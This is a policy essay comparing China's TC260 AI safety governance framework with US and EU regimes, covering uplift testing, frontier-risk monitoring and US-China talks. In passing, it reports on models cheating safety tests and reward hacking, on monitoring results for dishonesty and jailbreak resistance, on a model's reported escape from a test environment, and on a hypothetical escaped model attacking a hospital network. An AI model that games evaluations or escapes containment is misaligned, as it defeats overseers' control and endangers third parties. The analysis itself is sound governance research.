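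Both texts combine the two approaches to some degree. TC260 has added guidelines for each stage of a system's life and a procedure for managing agents. In 2024, NIST issued a companion profile on generative AI that lists specific risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The texts differ mainly in who does the judging. An organisation that uses the AI RMF measures itself against its own tolerance for risk, so an outsider can't easily say that it chose wrongly. With TC260's list, a regulator can ask a company what it did about each item.

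This is one reason to expect the Chinese framework to turn into rules more readily. Sheehan and Singer predicted in 2025 that China would probably turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. The draft grading standard, released ten months after version 2.0, gives their prediction some support, although it is not yet binding.

American guidance can also become compulsory, usually through contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers, notes that federal contractors must implement NIST's catalogue of security controls, which began as guidance. The lawyers expect something similar for NIST's new draft on data centres. The draft may therefore become a contractual requirement for companies that sell to the federal government, while remaining voluntary for those with only private customers. No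 such requirement is known for the AI RMF as a whole.

Another common comparison contrasts a broad Chinese list of risks with a narrow American focus on powerful models. OhmyNews bases this comparison on proposals debated in the US Congress, including audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. It says Version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, as well as some missing from American documents, such as cognitive warfare and the limits set by carbon neutrality.

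That is too strong as a description of American policy. The 2023 text of NIST's AI RMF covers misinformation and climate change. It is about ordinary organisations and everyday harms, so it resembles TC260's list more than the congressional debate does. The resemblance may shrink, because Washington has ordered NIST to drop environmental and social topics, including these two, while TC260 has given energy use and discrimination more space since 2024.

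### An open model that helps with chemistry

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a large language model. It first recruits 80 people with some training in chemistry and asks them to plan the production of a harmless substance that is about as difficult to make as a nerve agent. Forty may use the model, with its refusals switched off, and 40 have only a search engine. Twelve people succeed with the model and four with only a search engine.

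The difference of 20 percentage points is the model's "uplift". With groups this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. The developer has good evidence that the model helps, but only a rough idea of how much.

**Under the AI RMF**, the developer has no legal duty. If it followed the four functions, it would decide who can stop the release, consider what strangers might do with the weights, run a trial like this one and act on the result. NIST advises organisations facing catastrophic risks to halt development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks. That advice would support keeping the weights private, but the developer decides for itself whether 20 points amounts to a catastrophic risk.

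On 24 November 2026 NIST's centre for advanced AI asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American officials now use for AI in general. A common method of measurement would help outsiders compare one developer's 20-point result with another's, but someone would still have to choose a limit.

At the state level, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report on new models when they release them, but it doesn't forbid the release. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

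Under the EU AI Act, the developer's duties depend first on whether the model counts as having systemic risk. If it does, the usual exemptions for free and open-source models don't apply, and the developer has to assess and reduce the risk. A developer that has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must include chemical weapons among the risks it considers.

Suppose the developer's safety framework treats an uplift of 25 points as unacceptable. The measured uplift of 20 points is below that limit, but the Code calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty in the tests, and the top of the plausible range is 37. A trial with ten times as many people and the same success rates would narrow the range to about 15 to 25 points, which still reaches the limit. The developer should therefore withhold the weights until it has reduced the danger, for example by retraining the model on filtered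 data. The Code's safeguards also include refusal training, monitoring and phased access, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but these offer little protection once the weights are public.

The developer chooses the 25-point limit, so the European system is less strict than it looks. But the developer has to justify the limit, show it to the AI Office and keep to it. It would find it hard to explain raising the limit to 40 the week after the trial.

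The Act also leaves a gap for small open-source models. A small model specialised in chemistry might need only 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, well below the threshold. If its developer releases it for free under an open-source licence, most of the duties don't apply unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. NIST's and TC260's advice covers small models too, but it is voluntary.

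**Under TC260's framework**, the developer gets relevant advice on filtering training data and relevant warnings about open models, but no clear decision. The grading scheme is little help before the model has an application.

The principle of holding the safety "bottom line" supports keeping the weights private. But no known measure in any of the three editions sets a threshold of chemical ability above which a developer should do this. China's binding rules don't set such a threshold either, and it is unclear whether its draft export controls would cover uploading the weights.

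Independent evidence does exist in China. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from 15 leading developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It set this up partly because developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks. A Chinese official who wanted to question the release could use the platform's results, but neither the official nor the developer has to look at them.

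The AI Act also applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. A Chinese company whose model weights Europeans can download may therefore face firmer duties about chemical misuse from the EU than from the Chinese government.

### Rights and state security

Both the EU AI Act and China's framework address people's rights and public security, though Europeans often present the Act as a law to protect rights, while Chinese officials put more weight on state security. TC260's first principle in version 3.0 covers the public's lawful rights and interests as well as national security, and one entry on its list concerns models that give out false information about individuals. The EU counts threats to public security among the systemic risks of powerful models.

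Different aims often lead to the same control. Under the AI Act, companies that use high-risk AI will have to keep its logs for at least six months, the same minimum that China's Cybersecurity Law sets for network logs, so one logging system could satisfy both laws. Filtering weapons data, testing for backdoors and limiting an AI agent's permissions also serve different aims at once. Filtering out data on nerve gas, for example, helps protect both individuals and governments.

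The aims matter more in deciding who may use the logs. If a hiring program rejects a woman because of a gap in her employment, European law will give her a right to an explanation of the program's role in the decision, and the logs may help her show that the program was unfair. TC260's guidance also covers discrimination and public complaints, but it gives her no enforceable right, so she would have to rely on other Chinese laws or on an official choosing to look into her case.

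Controls on what a model may say differ the most. The EU's Code and TC260's framework both address manipulation. A European developer would measure whether its model can deceive people into changing their beliefs or behaviour. A Chinese developer also has to prevent prohibited political content, and the national standard for generative AI services requires tests for this. An accurate, neutral account of a banned protest movement would be harmless in the European test but could fail the Chinese one.

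A filter that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent works much like one that recognises criticism of the government, and a company can turn one into the other by changing its training examples. An outsider therefore can't tell what a Chinese or European safety filter protects without seeing what it blocks.

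## Whether the framework shows convergence on frontier safety

TC260's warnings about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control resemble those of American and European researchers. Some readers conclude that China and the West are converging on frontier safety, meaning that they increasingly agree about the large-scale dangers of the most capable models and how to handle them. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes in an essay for Tsinghua CISS that the United States and China are "beginning to converge" on the importance of AI safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) goes further, presenting a collection of Chinese statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate. MIRI, an American research organisation, wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a strong reason to look for a willing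 partner in Beijing.

To get from the framework to convergence, someone has to accept five premises:

1. TC260 names the same frontier risks as Western researchers and developers.
2. It means the same thing by them.
3. Its measures match the ones that leading Western developers have adopted.
4. Chinese developers act on those risks.
5. The text reflects what officials intend at home more than what they want foreigners to hear.

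Someone who accepts only the first claim can conclude that the two sides list similar concerns. They would need to accept the other claims as well to expect a Chinese laboratory and an American one to hold back the same dangerous model.

### The same risks, on a longer list

Convergence is easiest to accept in the names of the risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in 2024, and TC260 has since added the risks of models cheating in safety tests and agents starting cyberattacks. Much of the English-language evidence on frontier safety in China comes from Concordia AI, which also works with Chinese laboratories.

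Chinese and Western scientists already work together on these risks. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western researchers warning about advanced AI, as well as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The contributors took part as individuals, so their views don't bind a government or an employer. Their ideas could still reach the framework, since Wang Yingchun, one of the scholars who explained version 2.0 to the public, works at Zhou's laboratory.

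The lists differ most on AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) has separate thresholds for this ability. It is also extending its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models, because they could be dangerous before any customer has access. TC260 warns of self-improving AI in the preface to version 3.0 but doesn't list it among the inherent risks.

TC260 also lists many risks that Western frontier policies leave out, such as threats to ideology and foreign export controls. OhmyNews concludes that China and the United States go into negotiations with different definitions of the threat. But the longer list doesn't show that China takes the shared risks less seriously, since a government can worry about both nerve agents and political rumours. The extra risks matter when officials have to decide how to divide money and inspectors.

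### What "control" means

Brian Tse thinks Chinese and American experts agree on most of the risks but frame and rank them differently. The essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, shows the ranking fairly clearly. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen's top concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and cyber threats came second.

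According to The Standard, Chen wrote that two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. An American safety researcher might also call Mythos dangerous, but because criminals could steal it or it could escape from its developer. A security minister in Beijing also has to consider the risk of the model working as intended for a rival government. The two could therefore agree that Mythos is a frontier risk but want opposite responses to it.

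President Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 included his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. But DigiChina finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended. One possible clue is that Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险).

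TC260 has used the same two terms for two of its classes of risk since version 2.0, which came out ten months before the speech. The president's use of them is good evidence that the framework's language has reached the top of the government, but weak evidence about alignment. TC260's inherent risks include biased data and interrupted chip supplies as well as models that don't follow their users' instructions.

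Sheehan and Singer suggest another reason why the word "control" may mislead. They list among the party's fears the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". An agent that ignores everyone's instructions threatens both kinds of control, so a Chinese official and an American researcher both want to prevent it. But if a model helps a journalist get round censorship, it is under the journalist's control and not the party's. A Chinese regulator could call this a failure of control, while a Western researcher would see a model doing what its user asked.

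The meanings are closest for a specific incident, such as a model that breaks out of a test environment and into someone else's computers. People can agree that this happened and was bad without agreeing about extinction or censorship. Xiao Qian has proposed working at roughly this level. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises her argument that a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and that the two countries should look for narrow areas of shared risk. She recommends joint or parallel exercises and technical exchanges on evaluation. She also recommends talks about terminology and risk frameworks, so she presumably doesn't think the two sides already mean the same thing.

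Chinese officials may not have settled on what "safety" means. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, and cited version 2.0 as one place where it appeared. But the speaker also said that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it, which would explain why the framework contains several ideas of control.

### Advice without a trigger

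At least twelve frontier developers have published policies on catastrophic risk since the 2024 Seoul summit. A strong policy includes a capability threshold, tests before release, and a commitment to stop if the tests go badly.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", meaning levels of ability that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before launching the model to the public. The safety case is a detailed analysis that has to show how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

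The table compares this with two Chinese policies described earlier and with TC260's framework.

| | Threshold | Tests before release | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Safety case review once a model reaches a level | No public launch until the review shows manageable risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow lines for early warning, red lines for unacceptable risk | Evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities | At a red line |
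| DeepSeek | The model's strength compared with the best open-weight models and the global frontier | Tests without guardrails before it publishes the weights | No publication at the global frontier without a sufficient margin of safety |
| TC260 | Five risk levels for applications | Self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks, all recommended | Circuit breakers and one-click control for running systems in extreme situations |

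TC260's framework recommends plenty of relevant measures, such as filtering data and testing for safety, but it doesn't specify a test result at which a developer should keep a model private. It sets no such threshold even for a model that can guide a beginner through the production of a pathogen.

The framework can reasonably leave thresholds to technical standards, since TC260 writes for hospitals and banks as well as frontier laboratories, but the standards have not set them so far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the country's first national standards on AI security continued to focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

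Western policies also have a weakness that TC260's approach could avoid. Google DeepMind chooses its own thresholds and reviews its own safety cases, so the company decides what "manageable" means. A Chinese threshold backed by outside verification and official spot checks might be stronger than an American company's policy, but TC260 has proposed the checks without setting a threshold.

The Shanghai framework is the closest match to Western policy. *Chinese AI*, the page for an interview with Tse on the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from frontier AI. The page also lists a companion report that evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. These documents are good evidence that some Chinese specialists accept the Western method. But a laboratory and a social enterprise wrote them, so they can't show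 that the CAC or TC260 accepts it.

### What Chinese developers have done

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares Chinese and American models, provides the most systematic evidence about practice. It gives each model a capability score, based on tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws, and a safety score, based on tests such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. High capability with weak safeguards is the most worrying combination. The platform also gives each model a Risk Index for each of four risk areas.

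The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index of any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were much more capable than other models but about as safe.

The trends differed among developers within each country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every area. The indices for three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, rose early and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The sharpest warning about loss of control concerned xAI's Grok, also an American family.

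The falling indices fit the claim that Chinese developers act on frontier risks, but they could also be a side effect of training chatbots to refuse content banned in China, which may make them refuse more questions about pathogens too. The report mentioned no such fall for loss of control, where refusal training would help less. Concordia AI saw a similar split in early 2026.

Safeguards were still generally weak. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts, and 35% refused fewer than half. When testers tried 31 ways of getting past the safeguards, only the Claude and GPT families, and no Chinese family, consistently scored above 80 points. On an honesty test, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its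 abilities or intentions.

On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, its *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise counts against the claim that developers, whether Chinese or American, have the risks under control, although the indices don't measure the probability of a disaster.

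Developers have also made promises and changed some of their practices. Concordia AI recorded safety commitments by Chinese companies in early 2025. Its newsletter of 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October it reported that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi model, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without properly doing its task.

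A staged release of an open-weight model is useful if the developer first offers the model on its own servers or to a few testers, because it can then fix problems before the public can download the weights. But the delay protects people only if the developer is willing to change its plans when it finds something alarming. If a Chinese company kept a model's weights private because of a bad test result, that would be much better evidence of convergence than the delay.

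Some people in the industry doubt that Chinese developers face the same dangers yet. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were discussing. He said that Chinese model makers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. His suggestion is close to the opposite of a frontier safety policy, under which developers should prepare for a danger before they reach it.

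DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems more concerned. He co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times. Moonshot, by contrast, did not respond when Reuters asked about Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment, The Standard reports.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds that people in Chinese industry still focus on practical matters, including American chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance. This fits their incentives, since the filing rules can stop a launch, unlike TC260's advice on loss of control.

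Four apparently separate pieces of evidence come largely from one organisation, Concordia AI. It runs the monitor, helped write the Shanghai framework, contributed staff to the framework's companion report and publishes the newsletter that records the companies' promises. Concordia has also criticised Chinese models and standards, so there is no good reason to accuse it of promoting them, but a mistake in its outlook could affect all four pieces of evidence.

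None of this shows that companies acted because of TC260. The Shanghai laboratory released its framework two months before version 2.0, and Z.ai staged its release before version 3.0. These developers may have been responding to the same international debate as TC260's drafters.

### A domestic roadmap or a diplomatic message

The intended audience matters because officials have less reason to exaggerate their concern in a text for their own standards bodies. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that a framework aimed mainly at a domestic audience is more likely to reflect real Chinese thinking and to predict future standards. They judged version 2.0 to be mainly domestic. They thought it also let China lead by example abroad, without preparing for any specific international agreement.

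Geopolitechs reaches a similar view by looking at the institutions. It expected the CAC to stick to its domestic system while a new world AI organisation represented China and its allies abroad. It also described version 2.0 as an instruction manual, which suggests a domestic audience, because foreign governments have little use for instructions on keeping logs. But Geopolitechs also noted an increased international presence, with version 2.0 calling for global rules through the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS.

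The cooperation principle in TC260's version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative platform and calls for the early creation of a global governance framework with broad support. The release notice on 新华网 again ties the framework to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. On 15 September, within a day of the release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the new version as part of China's work on AI safety when journalists asked about American warnings, ETV Bharat reports.

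The release date is weaker evidence of a foreign audience than the English translation and the ministry's use of the text. Version 3.0 came out less than two weeks before a summit between Xi and President Trump, and Concordia AI's newsletter presented it as a guide to Chinese thinking before that meeting. But TC260 had published both earlier editions in the same week of September, so it would probably have released this one with or without a summit.

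Critics suspect that China's interest in AI safety is mostly a bargaining position. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes their argument that Beijing has long dissembled in arms control and military talks and would use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He favours narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

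The framework contains one good piece of evidence for the critics. TC260 lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI, so a Chinese negotiator could present the removal of chip restrictions as a safety measure. Chinese state media have also used the danger of losing control to argue against American policy. A Global Times editorial, quoted by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, said that excluding China from AI innovation would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

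ChinaFile also gives a reply to the critics, which is that China has become more attentive to the risks of frontier AI and has raised safety on its agenda because the technology has developed so quickly since the Biden administration. The two positions are compatible, since a government can bargain hard with a rival over AI and still fear what its own companies might build. Bad faith in negotiations would be a reason to distrust a Chinese promise, but not to assume that TC260's warnings are insincere.

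The stronger objection is about domestic priorities. Sheehan and Singer expect China's binding rules to remain focused mainly on controlling politically sensitive content, even though officials pay more attention to weapons and loss of control than before. If they are right, evidence that the framework is domestic supports the convergence argument less than it seems to. Such evidence makes the text a better guide to what the government will do, but so far the government has mostly regulated content.

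### The talks with Washington

Official talks would be a more direct test, because each government has to tell the other what it wants. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted. Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI counts this as a product of the talks, but the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

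Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Concordia AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. That aim fits TC260's warnings about criminals and terrorists, but it conflicts with China's support for open-weight models, which any non-state actor can download.

Chinese experts welcomed the talks with conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both sides to exchange methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents. She said China would not accept a place in risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US", and warned against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed that the two sides agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command and cooperate on loss of control over AI agents. Xie Feng,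 China's ambassador in Washington, spoke of a need to "check brakes before setting off".

They did not ask for a slower pace, and Chinese state media attacked the idea when American executives proposed it in September. CNA reports that China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The objection may be more about who proposed the pause than about whether the danger is real, but a Chinese laboratory would keep up its pace either way.

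The two governments also discussed AI during trade consultations in September. The state-run China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the summit that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

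In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Of the topics on the agenda, this one could do the most to bring the two sides' measures together, because TC260's advice is weakest on pre-release testing.

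Trump and Xi met again that month at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, which the American government funds, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Much of what is public about the November talks therefore depends on one American official's account, which is better evidence of Washington's hopes than of any promise by Beijing.

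The US position also weakens the convergence argument. At the same summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, although he added that people had to be careful with it. Both governments therefore want to keep building powerful AI and object to outsiders slowing them down. On that point they are closer to each other than to the Western researchers whose warnings TC260's text resembles.

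Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model escapes from a test in Shanghai and breaks into an American hospital's network. The warning channel would help only if the developer noticed and reported the incident, and an official in Beijing with the authority to call Washington judged it serious and called before the hospital worked out what had happened.
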